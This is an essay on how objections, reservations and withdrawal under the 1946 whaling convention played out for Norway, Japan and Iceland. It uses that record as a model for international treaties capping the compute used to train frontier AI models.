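# Opt-outs in the whaling convention as a model for international agreements on AI training

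## The whaling convention, its ban on commercial whaling, and the question for AI

Fifteen governments signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* in Washington on 2 December 1946. The treaty created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which every member government has one vote, and gave it power to write the rules for hunting whales. In 1982 the Commission set the catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, and this moratorium still stands. At the Commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution that would have opened a path to resuming commercial whaling, but it was dropped on the last day, as Alberts reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

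Three countries have nevertheless kept whaling. Norway objected to the ban when it was new, so the ban has never applied to it. Iceland left the convention and rejoined with a reservation to the ban. Japan objected, dropped its objection, hunted under research permits and finally left the convention.

The record of opt-outs in the whaling convention is relevant to several researchers' proposals for an international agreement to limit the training of the most powerful AI models. Like the 1946 convention, such an agreement would need rules that can change quickly and the consent of governments that dislike being outvoted.

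### A treaty in two layers

The whaling convention proper consists of eleven short articles that set up the Commission and lay down general duties. An annex, called the Schedule, contains the specific rules on protected species, open seasons, closed waters, minimum lengths, maximum catches, permitted gear and the records that whalers must keep. Article I makes the Schedule an integral part of the convention, so its rules have the same legal force as the articles.

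The two layers differ in how hard they are to change. Under Article V, the Commission can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority of the members voting, not counting abstentions. The amendment takes effect ninety days after the Commission notifies governments, except for a government that objects in time. No parliament has to ratify the change. The Commission uses this power routinely. Its 2011 amendments took effect in January 2012, and the International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019) contains others that took effect on 29 December 2018.

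The articles have no such procedure. In 1956 the members wanted to extend the definition of a "whale catcher" to helicopters and other aircraft, and to add methods of inspection to the subjects that the Schedule may regulate. Both changes meant amending the articles, which required a separate protocol. The protocol could enter into force only after every member had ratified or adhered to it, so a single government could have delayed both changes.

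Article V also restricts what the Commission may write into the Schedule. Amendments must be based on scientific findings and take into account the interests of the whaling industry and its customers. They may not limit the number or nationality of factory ships (vessels that process whales at sea) or assign a quota to a particular ship or shore station. The Commission can therefore cap the total catch from a stock but not divide it among ships. The requirement for scientific findings became the basis of the main legal complaint against the moratorium.

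### How the Commission adopted the moratorium

In 1972, a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but for a decade supporters lacked the votes in the Commission. It had about twenty members through the 1970s, and eight to ten of them sided with Japan, more than enough to block a three-quarters majority. A 1981 vote on the ban split 16 to 8 with three abstentions, short of three-quarters (Reuters, 1981). Eighteen countries joined between 1980 and 1982, most of them sympathetic to a ban. Apart from the 1981 vote, these figures come from a congressional staff report printed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), which is also the fullest account of what followed. The report is partisan, since the United States was campaigning for the ban.

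The Commission had five proposals to end commercial whaling on its agenda when it met in Brighton in July 1982. Supporters of a ban settled on the Seychelles' proposal, which delayed the ban for three years so that the industry could wind down. It passed on 23 July by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions. Abstentions didn't count, so it needed 24 of the other 32 votes. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against it.

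Some governments that favoured protecting whales feared that the whaling states would leave the Commission all at once, and the Netherlands, until then a firm supporter of conservation, had serious doubts for that reason. In return for the vote on the ban, the conservationist states agreed to abstain when the whaling states proposed high catch limits for the years before it began. A committee of the whole membership had recommended a limit of 2,467 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere, but the final limit was 7,072. The whaling states did not promise to refrain from objecting to the ban, and by mid-November four of the seven states that had voted against it (Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union) had objected.

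The ban is in paragraph 10(e) of *The Schedule* of the International Whaling Commission. It sets "catch limits for the killing for commercial purposes of whales from all stocks" at zero, starting with the 1985/86 pelagic season (whaling on the open sea, which in the Antarctic runs from November to April) and the 1986 coastal season, "and thereafter". The Commission also agreed to keep the ban under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider changing the paragraph and setting "other catch limits". The ban does not cover aboriginal subsistence hunting, which has separate limits in paragraph 13.

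That wording means the whaling states have to win the next vote. The ban has no expiry date, and the review clause obliges the Commission only to consider a change. Any limit above zero requires a new amendment to the Schedule, which again needs three-quarters of the votes. According to the staff report, the Seychelles proposal meant that the whaling states would need to assemble that majority separately for each stock they wanted to hunt. The three-quarters rule, which had protected the whalers for a decade, now protected the ban. Years after the 1990 review deadline, the International Whaling Commission (1998) recorded in its annual report for 1997–98 that the zero limits "remained unchanged".

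Whether the members agreed to this is still disputed. Morishita and Goodman (2011), in *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment*, argue from the Commission's documents and a literal reading of the paragraph that nobody meant the ban to be permanent. They have a good textual case, since a clause that provides for "other catch limits" plainly leaves room for some whaling. But the text sets no consequence for a review that ends without agreement, and in that case the zero catch limit stays in place.

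### Objections, reservations and withdrawal

Treaty lawyers use the word "objection" for two different acts. In the whaling convention, it usually means an objection to an amendment, in which a member notifies the Commission by a deadline that a new Schedule rule will not bind it. Norway did this with paragraph 10(e). "Objection" on its own has this meaning below.

A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general treaty about treaties, defines a reservation as a unilateral statement by which a state, on signing, ratifying or joining, "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect" of certain provisions as they apply to itself. Iceland made one in October 2002, when it rejoined the whaling convention "with a reservation with respect to paragraph 10(e)". The word "purports" matters because other members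 can object to a reservation, which means refusing to accept it. Eighteen governments, including Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, objected to Iceland's.

Article XI of the whaling convention lets a government leave the treaty altogether on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January of that year. Other members then have a month from receiving a copy of the notice to announce that they will leave on the same date. Iceland's first membership ended this way on 30 June 1992.

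A state that objects to a rule or makes a valid reservation is exempt from that rule, but it stays in the treaty and is still bound by the other rules. Norway, for example, is not bound by the ban on commercial whaling in paragraph 10(e), so its whalers may kill minke whales commercially. But under paragraph 6 they may not use the cold harpoon, which carries no explosive. The Commission extended its ban on that harpoon to minke whales in 1981, and Norway objected to that rule too, but withdrew the objection in July 1985. Norway must also report the date, position, species, sex and length of each whale its whalers take, and send the Commission copies of its whaling laws.

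### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

The whaling convention has its own exit clause. The Vienna Convention supplies default rules for treaties without one, but it applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has come into force for them. It therefore does not cover the whaling convention, but it would cover a new agreement on AI between parties to the Vienna Convention.

Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 deals with a treaty that has no provision on its own termination and none on withdrawal. The starting point is that nobody may leave. There are two exceptions: the parties can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that relies on either must give at least twelve months' notice. Both exceptions invite argument,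 and the second especially so. A government that wanted to abandon a limit on AI training could call the limit a temporary precaution which any party may reconsider. Its partners could answer that the limit is worth little once one leading developer walks away. (A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances is a separate ground for leaving, under Article 62, with strict conditions of its own.)

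Two further defaults show how unusual the whaling arrangement is. Under Article 44, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. Under Article 40, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so a government that does nothing stays under the old rule. Under the whaling convention, a government accepts the new rule unless it openly refuses within ninety days.

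### Why a limit on AI training raises the same question

Developers build an AI model by training it: computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, over and over, until its output improves. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, keeps them 40 per cent busy and runs them for thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The run then comes to

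10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

A training cap is a legal limit on that total for any one model. Like a catch limit, it is a single number that a committee can raise or lower, and it would soon need changing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such agreements might end, points out that a cap does not stop progress even when it lies below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models that fit under it. If algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a run at the unchanged cap produces what would have taken eight times the cap at the outset. Parties that wanted to hold ability steady would have to lower the cap repeatedly. They may also want to raise it, and Finke envisages gradual increases, each made once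 the parties have met an agreed condition.

A procedure that requires every member to ratify, as the 1956 protocol did, could hardly keep pace with this. Letting a majority change the cap for everyone would be faster, but each government would have to accept future limits it has not seen, set by votes it may lose, on a technology it may regard as central to its economy and defence. Finke expects governments to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and therefore to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out. Finke argues that signatories are more likely to break an agreement that gives them too little flexibility. These predictions concern negotiations that have not taken place, but the Brighton meeting lends them some support, since fear of a mass walkout there was strong enough to delay the ban by three years and allow the whaling states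 several thousand more whales.

The whaling convention offers a middle course, in which three-quarters of the members can change the rule quickly and a government that cannot accept the change can refuse it and remain a member. This is attractive for a cap on AI training, but the governments most likely to refuse a lower cap are the ones whose companies do the largest training runs.

As of December 2026, no treaty in force caps AI training. Such caps exist only in proposals, none of which appears to be modeled on the whaling convention. Any comparison has to start from the treaty texts and from what Norway, Iceland and Japan did under the whaling convention.

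## Objecting to a new rule: Norway and Japan

Norway and Japan both objected to the moratorium in November 1982, and for a few years their objections allowed both to hunt whales commercially. Norway's objection still stands, and its whalers still hunt while the country remains a party to the convention. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and could not lodge it again.

### The procedure in Article V(3)

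After the Commission amends the Schedule, its Secretary notifies every member government, and each has ninety days to object. If none does, the amendment takes effect for everyone. If any government objects, the amendment stays suspended for all members and a second period of ninety days begins. Other governments may object until that period ends or until thirty days after the last objection received within it, whichever is later. The amendment then takes effect, at most about 210 days after notice, for every government that has not objected. It takes effect for an objector only if that government withdraws its objection.

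The letters in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1985) document one objection from start to finish. In July 1985 the Commission classified the minke whales of the north-eastern Atlantic, the stock that Norway hunts, as a "Protection Stock". The Secretary sent out the amendment on 2 August, which set the first deadline for objections at 31 October. On 29 October the Secretary told members that Norway had objected and that the others now had until 29 January 1986 to do so. No other government objected, and on 29 January the new classification took effect for every member except Norway.

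The moratorium came into force on 3 February 1983. Counting back two ninety-day periods puts the notice at about 7 August 1982, two weeks after the vote, and the first deadline for objections at about 5 November. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (Sumi, 1989) dates the objections of Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union to 4 November, so they came at the very end of the first period. Peru had also objected by mid-November. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea, which had also voted against the moratorium, then had until February to object but did not, so it bound them.

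The thirty-day extension seems to have applied a year earlier. At its 1981 meeting the Commission adopted a zero catch limit for western North Pacific sperm whales and extended the ban on the cold harpoon to minke whales. The catch limit came into force on 8 February 1982 and the harpoon rule, to which five governments had objected, on 8 March. If the last of those objections reached the Secretary on about 6 February, two days before the second period ran out, the thirty-day extension would explain the later date.

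A second objection period makes sense because whaling states compete with one another. A state may be willing to accept a lower limit as long as its competitors accept it too. With only one deadline, a competitor could object on the last day and hunt freely while everyone else held back. The second period lets each government decide again once it knows who has opted out. The drawback is that one objection can set off others.

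The convention sets very few conditions for objecting. Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law who defends Japan's whaling, calls the right to object "absolute and unqualified", and the text supports this. A government does not have to give reasons, although Norway did in 1985. It may also object to only part of a rule. When the Commission created a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean in 1994, Japan objected only to the sanctuary's coverage of Antarctic minke whales. A government does not need a whaling industry to object, either. According to the International Whaling Commission, the Czech Republic, which has no coast, objected to amendments from four annual meetings in a row. The amendments from the last of these meetings, in 2011, only updated the dates of the whaling seasons. Because of the objection, they did not bind the other members until January 2012, about six months after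 the meeting.

The only strict condition is the deadline. A government may withdraw an objection at any time, but it may not lodge one late, and nothing in the article allows it to revive one it has withdrawn. After the deadline, the number of governments objecting to a rule can therefore fall but not rise, unless the Commission amends the same rule again.

### Why the drafters included it

The United States proposed the objection clause while governments were drafting the convention, according to Sumi. The treaty's terms suggest why the others wanted it. Under Article X, the convention could come into force only after at least six governments had ratified it, including the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so any of those five could have blocked it. Under the draft, a three-quarters majority could rewrite the catch rules every year. A government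 with a whaling fleet could agree to that more easily if it knew it could refuse any particular change.

This explanation is an inference from the text, but it fits how such bodies worked. Sumi points out that no international fishery organisation could make rules against the will of its members. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association et al v. American Cetacean Society et al* (1986) likewise describes nations' ability to opt out of Schedules adopted over their objections as "part of the scheme" of the whaling convention.

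### The four objections to the moratorium

The Schedule's footnote to paragraph 10(e) names only Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union as objectors. Some lists also include Chile, but it had abstained in the vote (Zimmerman 1987, *Baldrige/Murazumi Agreement*).

Peru withdrew its objection on 22 July 1983, less than six months after the ban came into force. The Soviet Union kept its objection and continued whaling. In the 1985/86 Antarctic season, the first that the ban covered, Soviet whalers killed 3,028 minke whales and Japanese whalers 1,941, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. Russia inherited the Soviet membership and objection, so the moratorium still does not bind it. Yet the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) lists only Norway, Iceland and Japan as whaling nations today. Russia has kept its exemption for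 decades without using it, and the convention does not penalize it for this.

The International Whaling Commission treats whaling under objection as lawful. The key to its *Total catches since 1986* lists "whaling under objection" under a different code from illegal catches by members.

However, an objection protects a government only against the amendment it names, and the Commission can reach the same result with another amendment. Paragraph 10(c) of the Schedule forbids commercial whaling on any Protection Stock, independently of the moratorium in paragraph 10(e). When the Commission put the north-eastern minke whales in that category in 1985, Norway needed a second objection to keep its hunt legal, because its 1982 objection covered only the moratorium. If Norway had overlooked the Secretary's letter of 2 August, its hunt would have been illegal by November.

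Japan and the Soviet Union saw the same risk. According to International Whaling Commission letters, when the Secretary proposed to enter the new zero limits in the Schedule's tables as a purely editorial change, both governments asked for a note that the zeros did not bind governments that had objected to paragraph 10(e). Japan thought this was obvious but wanted it in writing to prevent misinterpretation.

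### Norway's hunt

Before the moratorium, Norwegian whalers killed about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling. Norway's objection allowed them to continue, but the government stopped the commercial hunt in 1988. High North News attributes the halt to strong international criticism. The hunt resumed in 1993, when whalers took 157 animals under the objection. The annual catch rose to more than 700 in 2014 and has since fallen.

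Norway sets its own quotas, although the convention does not require an objector to replace the limit it has refused. It calculates them with procedures that the Commission developed, and since 1996 it has counted whales in the hunting areas every year, High North News reports. This goes beyond what the convention requires, but a later Norwegian government could change the policy without breaking the convention.

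In recent years, the size and success of Norway's whaling fleet have limited the catch, rather than the quota. Nine vessels took 507 whales in 2023 from a quota of 1,000, and eleven took 415 in 2024, or 36 per cent of a quota of 1,157. Up to thirty boats used to take part. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which opposes the hunt, reported that Norway still raised the quota to 1,406 for 2025. *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*, from ORCA, which also opposes the hunt, reports a further increase for 2026. The objection gives Norway the right to a much larger hunt than its whalers carry out.

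Norway is only partly bound, but its remaining duties are fairly detailed. Besides reporting each catch and using explosive harpoons, it must ensure that its whalers kill no suckling calves or females with calves. It may open the minke season for no more than six continuous months a year. It must report how many whales the crews struck but lost, and where possible the crews must collect tissue from the whales they kill for scientists to analyse. Under Article IX, Norway must prosecute offenders and send the Commission full details of each infraction its inspectors report, including the penalty imposed.

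Norway reports its catches and other data to the Commission, as ORCA acknowledges, but its critics question how anyone can check this information. Norway used to require its whaling vessels to carry an electronic monitoring device, the "blue box". It dropped the requirement from 2023, and the Environmental Investigation Agency says that no monitoring now takes place.

Whether this breaches the convention is less clear. Paragraph 21 of the Schedule requires inspectors on factory ships and at land stations, and one on any catcher that functions as a factory ship. It does not mention Norway's kind of whaling, which the Schedule calls "small-type whaling" and defines as hunting minke and certain other small species from vessels with mounted harpoon guns. But a boat whose crew cuts up whales on deck is arguably functioning as a factory ship. In either case, the government whose whalers are being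 inspected appoints and pays the inspectors. The Schedule also lets other members place observers on factory ships and at land stations, but the Commission cannot penalise a government that reports badly. The Commission gets Norway's figures because Norway stayed in the convention, and it relies on Norway to make sure they are right.

### The American laws against objectors

The Commission cannot punish its members, but the United States could make whaling expensive under two laws that Congress passed, the first in 1971.

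The first was the Pelly Amendment, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to notify the President when the nationals of a foreign country fish in a way that would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme. After this notice, called a certification, the President decides whether to ban imports of fish products from that country and must explain the decision to Congress within sixty days.

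Congress wrote the Pelly Amendment because Danish crews were catching Atlantic salmon despite a ban by the fisheries commission for the north-west Atlantic. Denmark had objected to the ban and was therefore exempt from it, as Zimmerman recounts. So the law was meant from the beginning to reach countries that were acting within their treaty rights. Twenty-five years earlier, the United States had itself proposed the clause that gave whaling states such rights.

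The Secretary first used the law over whaling in 1974. Japan and the Soviet Union had objected to a limit of 5,000 Antarctic minke whales for the 1973/74 season. They argued that the limit should be 8,000, and each announced that it would take 4,000. The Soviet Union took 4,000 and Japan 3,713, together more than one and a half times the limit. The Secretary certified both countries but advised against a trade ban, which would have been costly at home and caused friction abroad. After the two countries agreed to accept the next season's limits, President Ford imposed no ban. In 1978 the Secretary certified Chile, Peru and South Korea, which were whaling outside the Commission. Within two months all three had joined or promised to join.

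Five certifications had brought no sanctions, though each had brought a concession. Some in Congress thought this a fair result for a quiet threat. Others thought the threat would soon stop working if no President carried it out, and in 1979 they won the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment. Under the amendment, if a country is certified for undermining the whaling convention in particular, the Secretary of State must cut its fishing allocation, the share of fish its fleet may catch within 200 miles of the American coast, by at least half, and the President has no say in it. Senator Packwood told the Senate that the law would force Japan and the Soviet Union to choose between whaling and fishing, and that any country in its right mind would choose fishing.

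### How Japan gave up its objection

Japan's fleet caught about $500 million worth of fish a year in American waters, by Zimmerman's figures, so certification would have cost it at least $250 million.

The confrontation was over sperm whales and came before the moratorium took effect. In 1981 the Commission lowered the limit for the western North Pacific from 890 sperm whales to zero, by 25 votes to one. Japan cast the only vote against the change and then objected to it. The Commission allowed Japan 450 whales in 1982 and 400 in 1983. In 1984 this allowance ended and the limit returned to zero, but Japan's objection still exempted it. That autumn the United States warned Japan that whaling under the objection might lead to certification.

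On 13 November 1984 Malcolm Baldrige, the Secretary of Commerce, and Yasushi Murazumi, Japan's chargé d'affaires in Washington, exchanged letters setting out a two-stage bargain. In the first stage, Japan would withdraw its objection to the sperm whale limit by 13 December, effective 1 April 1988. Its whalers could meanwhile take up to 400 sperm whales in each of the 1984 and 1985 seasons. In the second, Japan would withdraw its objection to the moratorium by 1 April 1985, effective April 1988. It could then take 200 sperm whales in each of the next two seasons, as well as other species within limits acceptable to the United States. Baldrige would not certify Japan as long as it kept its side of the bargain.

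So Japan gave up its objection in exchange for about three more years of whaling without sanctions. The delayed date made the bargain possible. Article V(3) exempts an objector until the date it withdraws its objection, and Japan used this to turn a permanent exemption into a timetable for closing its whaling industry. Japan carried out the first stage on 11 December. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Night Note to President Reagan* (1984), Senator Packwood called the agreement the best the United States could get, and everyone at the briefing considered the second stage more critical.

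Several conservation groups had gone to court five days before the agreement. They argued that a country which exceeds the Commission's limits diminishes the effectiveness of the convention by definition, so Baldrige had to certify Japan. On 5 March 1985 a district court agreed and ordered the certification. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1986), Japan announced one month later that it would withdraw its objection to the moratorium only if the American government got this ruling reversed. An appeals court upheld the order in August, so Japan's objection stayed in place.

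The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the order on 30 June 1986, by five votes to four. Justice White wrote for the majority that neither law defines "diminish the effectiveness" or says that every catch above a limit must lead to certification. The Secretary could reasonably conclude that a firm date for the end of Japanese commercial whaling would do more for whales than sanctions that Japan defied. The Court also stated that Japan "was accordingly not in breach of its obligations under the Convention", since it had objected in time.

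Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the majority had ignored Secretary Baldrige's own statement. In July 1984 Baldrige had assured Packwood in writing that any commercial whaling after the moratorium began would clearly diminish the Commission's effectiveness. Less than four months later he agreed to let Japan continue commercial whaling until 1988. Zimmerman called the agreement an abuse of discretion and believed Japan had no intention of dismantling its whaling industry. The Justice Department answered that the agreement had produced the first binding commitment from the leading whaling nation to stop commercial whaling completely.

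Events supported part of each view. After the ruling, Japan withdrew its objection as agreed. The moratorium then applied to Japan from 1 May 1987 for whaling on the open sea, from 1 October 1987 for coastal whaling of minke and Bryde's whales, and from 1 April 1988 for coastal sperm whaling, which allowed each kind of whaling to finish a last season. Japan's last whaling company dissolved on 27 November 1987. But on 23 December a Japanese vessel left for the Antarctic to hunt minke whales under a research permit, which the convention allows without an objection.

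### Whether a country may punish a lawful objection

The Japanese whaling and fishing associations had argued more broadly in the lower courts that if the convention allows a government to object, other members violate international law when they punish it for objecting. The appeals court rejected this argument in a footnote, quoted in the case note *American Cetacean Society v. Baldrige* (1986), saying that the convention does not prohibit members from "acting unilaterally to force an objecting member" to comply. Sumi calls the outcome the law of the jungle, since the right to object means little if a stronger country can make it too expensive to use.

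Sumi is persuasive on the politics, but the court had the better reading of the treaty. Article V(3) determines an objector's obligations under the Schedule. It does not require other members to keep granting the objector favours, such as an allocation of fish in American waters. A ban on imports is harder to defend, because a country may have promised in trade treaties to keep its market open. The Supreme Court did not settle the matter, since it held that Baldrige did not have to certify Japan. It did not suggest that certification would have been unlawful, and it described it as something he was "otherwise empowered to make".

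### Why the threat worked on Japan

The threat to Japan's fishing was strong because certification would have triggered the cut automatically and the loss was large, but neither condition lasted. On 10 February 1988 the new Secretary of Commerce, William Verity, certified Japan over its research whaling. President Reagan applied the Packwood-Magnuson cut in April, but by then the United States was allocating Japan no fish, so halving the allocation had no effect. He declined to ban Japanese fish imports under the Pelly Amendment. Sumi describes the sanctions as purely symbolic. Japan had given up a permanent exemption to protect its fishing rights, and it lost those rights within four years.

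The United States certified the Soviet Union under the same law in April 1985 for exceeding its share of the Antarctic minke catch, and halved its fishing allocation. The Soviet fleet stopped commercial whaling two years later, but the Soviet Union, unlike Japan, never withdrew its objection.

The United States could use only the weaker law, the Pelly Amendment, against Norway, because Norway's fleet fished mainly in its own part of the North Atlantic. Baldrige certified Norway on 9 June 1986. On 4 August Reagan announced that he would impose no sanctions, because Norway had given assurances of future compliance. After Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the Secretary of Commerce certified it again. President Clinton had officials list products he might ban, but he banned none of them. American officials certified Iceland in 2004, 2011 and 2014, and Presidents Bush and Obama responded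 with diplomatic measures but no trade restrictions. In each case, sanctions would have started a trade dispute with a NATO ally, at some cost to American importers, over a few hundred whales at most.

Norway stopped commercial whaling for five years under pressure that included American certification. It gave assurances about its conduct but kept its objection, so in 1993 it could resume commercial whaling without asking the Commission or winning a vote. Japan had withdrawn its objection, so it could continue whaling only under research permits, and it eventually had to leave the convention to hunt commercially again.

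## Joining with a reservation: Iceland

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982 but did not object to it before the deadline in February 1983. It left the convention in 1992 and came back in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), which in its view gives it the same exemption Norway kept by objecting. The Commission refused the reservation twice before admitting Iceland by a single vote. Nineteen governments then objected to the reservation, and no court has ruled on whether it is valid.

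### Departure and return

In 1990, the deadline for the Commission's review of the ban, and again in 1991, Iceland proposed catch limits that it thought sustainable. The Commission rejected both proposals, according to *Iceland and European Union Accession* (Davies, 2011). On 27 December 1991, five days before the deadline for giving notice to leave the following summer, the Icelandic government announced its withdrawal. The fisheries minister called the Commission "no longer a viable forum" and argued that Iceland had to manage whales like any other marine resource because they ate more seafood than Icelandic fishermen caught.

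After 30 June 1992 the moratorium no longer applied to Iceland, but Iceland did not resume commercial whaling for another fourteen years. It helped to found a smaller North Atlantic body instead. Davies thinks that leaving the Commission reduced Iceland's international influence and weakened the whaling states' side there, and that Iceland tried to return for these reasons.

A government joins the convention by sending an instrument of adherence to the United States. The United States is the depositary, which means that it keeps the treaty's records and notifies the other members. Iceland's first instrument, dated 8 June 2001, contained the reservation. When the Commission met in London that July, its members disagreed about the reservation and about whether the Commission had any power to judge it. The International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) records three votes:

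- By 19 votes to 18, the Commission decided that it could determine the reservation's legal status.
- By 19 votes to none, with three abstentions, it refused to accept the reservation. Sixteen governments would not take part because they believed the vote was illegal.
- By 18 votes to 16, with three abstentions, it upheld the chairman's ruling that Iceland could attend only as an observer.

Iceland sent a new instrument with an identical reservation on 14 May 2002, just before the annual meeting in Shimonoseki, Japan. The chairman ruled that the 2001 decision still stood, and the Commission upheld the ruling by 25 votes to 20. Just Food reported that the British fisheries minister, Elliot Morley, welcomed Iceland's wish to rejoin but said it would have to accept the Commission's key decisions. Iceland walked out. The Government of Iceland argued in its *Statement by Iceland* that under Article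 X a state becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument. It said that the depositary's only job was to tell the other members, and that the Commission had nothing to vote on.

The Commission next met on 14 October 2002 in Cambridge, England, for a special meeting, mainly to agree a catch limit for indigenous hunters of bowhead whales in Alaska and the Russian far east. Iceland had deposited a third instrument four days earlier. "After a series of procedural votes", according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), the members agreed by 19 votes to 18 that Iceland belonged to the Commission. Davies describes the deciding motion more exactly, as stating that the 2001 decisions did not bind the chairman. Iceland's membership followed from that vote.

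Iceland lost in May by 25 votes to 20 and won in October by 19 to 18, because seven fewer members voted against it. The Commission had 50 members by then, and those that did not vote were absent or ineligible, according to Down To Earth's *On thin ice*. Two of the 19 votes in favour were especially odd.

One of the yes votes was Sweden's. Enviweb's *Swedes say supporting Iceland whaling was a mistake* reports that within days Sweden's environment ministry called the vote a mistake and said the country still opposed whaling and would try to undo the result. If Sweden had voted no, Iceland would have lost by 18 votes to 19.

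The other was Iceland's own vote. The chairman let Iceland vote on the motion that would make it a member, a decision Davies calls controversial. Without that vote, the motion would have tied at 18 and failed for lack of a majority.

In *Iceland's membership of International Whaling Commission*, Greenpeace attributed nine of the 19 votes to another group, small states such as Dominica, Palau and Benin that received fisheries aid from Japan. Greenpeace was campaigning against Iceland's return, and the aid does not prove that Japan bought the votes. But Iceland could not have won without most of these nine votes.

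### What Iceland promised

The reservation itself is a single sentence that names paragraph 10(e). Three undertakings follow it in the October 2002 instrument.

Iceland promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006. After that, it would not authorise any while the Commission was making progress on the Revised Management Scheme, a planned set of rules for calculating and policing commercial catch limits. This second promise would lapse if the members completed the scheme but then failed to lift the moratorium within a reasonable time. Iceland also promised never to allow commercial whaling "without a sound scientific basis and an effective management and enforcement scheme".

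Only the 2006 date is precise. The instrument does not specify who decides whether talks are progressing, how long a reasonable time is or what counts as a sound scientific basis, so in practice Iceland decides. Norway made no comparable promises when it objected in 1982, because an objector needs nobody's consent. Iceland needed to win over a few governments and could offer them a four-year delay without giving up much, because it was not whaling commercially.

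The reservation covers only paragraph 10(e). Iceland therefore accepted the rest of the Schedule when it rejoined, including rules the Commission had adopted in its absence, such as the 1994 Southern Ocean sanctuary. Like Norway, it is partly bound. It also regained the right to object to future amendments.

### The Vienna Convention's rules on reservations

The whaling convention does not mention reservations, so lawyers on both sides turned to the Vienna Convention. That treaty does not formally cover a 1946 agreement, and the United States, the whaling convention's depositary, has not ratified it. But Davies notes that its articles on reservations arguably restate customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. Iceland took the same position.

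Article 19 allows a state to make a reservation when it joins a treaty unless the treaty prohibits the reservation, the treaty permits only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The whaling convention does not expressly prohibit reservations or list permitted ones, so most of Iceland's opponents argued that its reservation was incompatible with the convention's object and purpose.

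Under Article 20, each party normally decides for itself whether to accept a reservation, and a party that stays silent for twelve months counts as having accepted it. If a party objects, the treaty still enters into force between it and the reserving state unless the objector definitely states the opposite. For treaties that set up an international organisation, Article 20(3) instead requires the organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

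Under Article 21, a reservation changes the rule for both sides between the reserving state and a party that has accepted it. If a party has objected but kept the treaty in force with the reserving state, the provisions concerned do not apply between the two "to the extent of the reservation".

For a catch limit, these two outcomes are almost the same. Suppose an Icelandic crew kills a fin whale for sale. Japan did not object to Iceland's reservation, so the reservation removes the zero limit between those two countries. The United States objected but kept the treaty in force with Iceland, so the zero limit does not apply between them either. An objection can hurt the reserving state when a treaty exchanges benefits, because the objector can withhold its side of the exchange. Here the United States could only have declared itself free of the moratorium towards Iceland, which would have been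 pointless because it had no wish to hunt whales commercially and owed the same limit to everyone else.

All of this assumes that the reservation is permissible. Linderfalk's *Why severability?* points out that Article 21 of the Vienna Convention states the effects of permissible reservations only, and that the Convention has no similar provision for invalid ones. If Iceland's reservation fails under Article 19, the Vienna Convention does not settle whether Iceland is a party to the whaling convention without its reservation or not a party at all.

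### The nineteen objections

The register of objections under the International Whaling Commission's founding treaty lists nineteen objections to Iceland's reservation, from Sweden's on 27 November 2002 to Portugal's on 16 June 2003. Davies also gives nineteen, though some sources count eighteen. All nineteen arrived within twelve months of the reservation. The objecting states took different positions on the treaty's force between themselves and Iceland.

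| Is the convention in force with Iceland? | Objecting governments | What follows for Iceland's whaling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, expressly | Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, United States | The moratorium does not apply, if the reservation is permissible |
| No statement | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Finland, France, Monaco, Peru, San Marino, United Kingdom | The same, because Article 20 presumes that the treaty is in force |
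| No | Italy, Mexico, New Zealand | Iceland owes these three governments nothing under the convention |
| Yes, and without the reservation | Sweden | The moratorium binds Iceland |

The six governments in the top row did not all follow the same reasoning. Australia called the reservation prohibited and Spain called it incompatible with the convention's object and purpose, yet both kept the treaty in force without explaining on what terms. Portugal was clearer about the terms, understanding that "the remainder of the Convention", which excludes paragraph 10(e), might apply between itself and Iceland.

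Italy, Mexico and New Zealand responded most harshly, by refusing to accept Iceland as a party, but this would have freed Iceland from more obligations than the reservation did. Besides being free of the moratorium, a non-party does not have to report its catches or prosecute offenders. The refusal also had little practical effect, because Iceland still votes in the Commission, to which all three countries belong.

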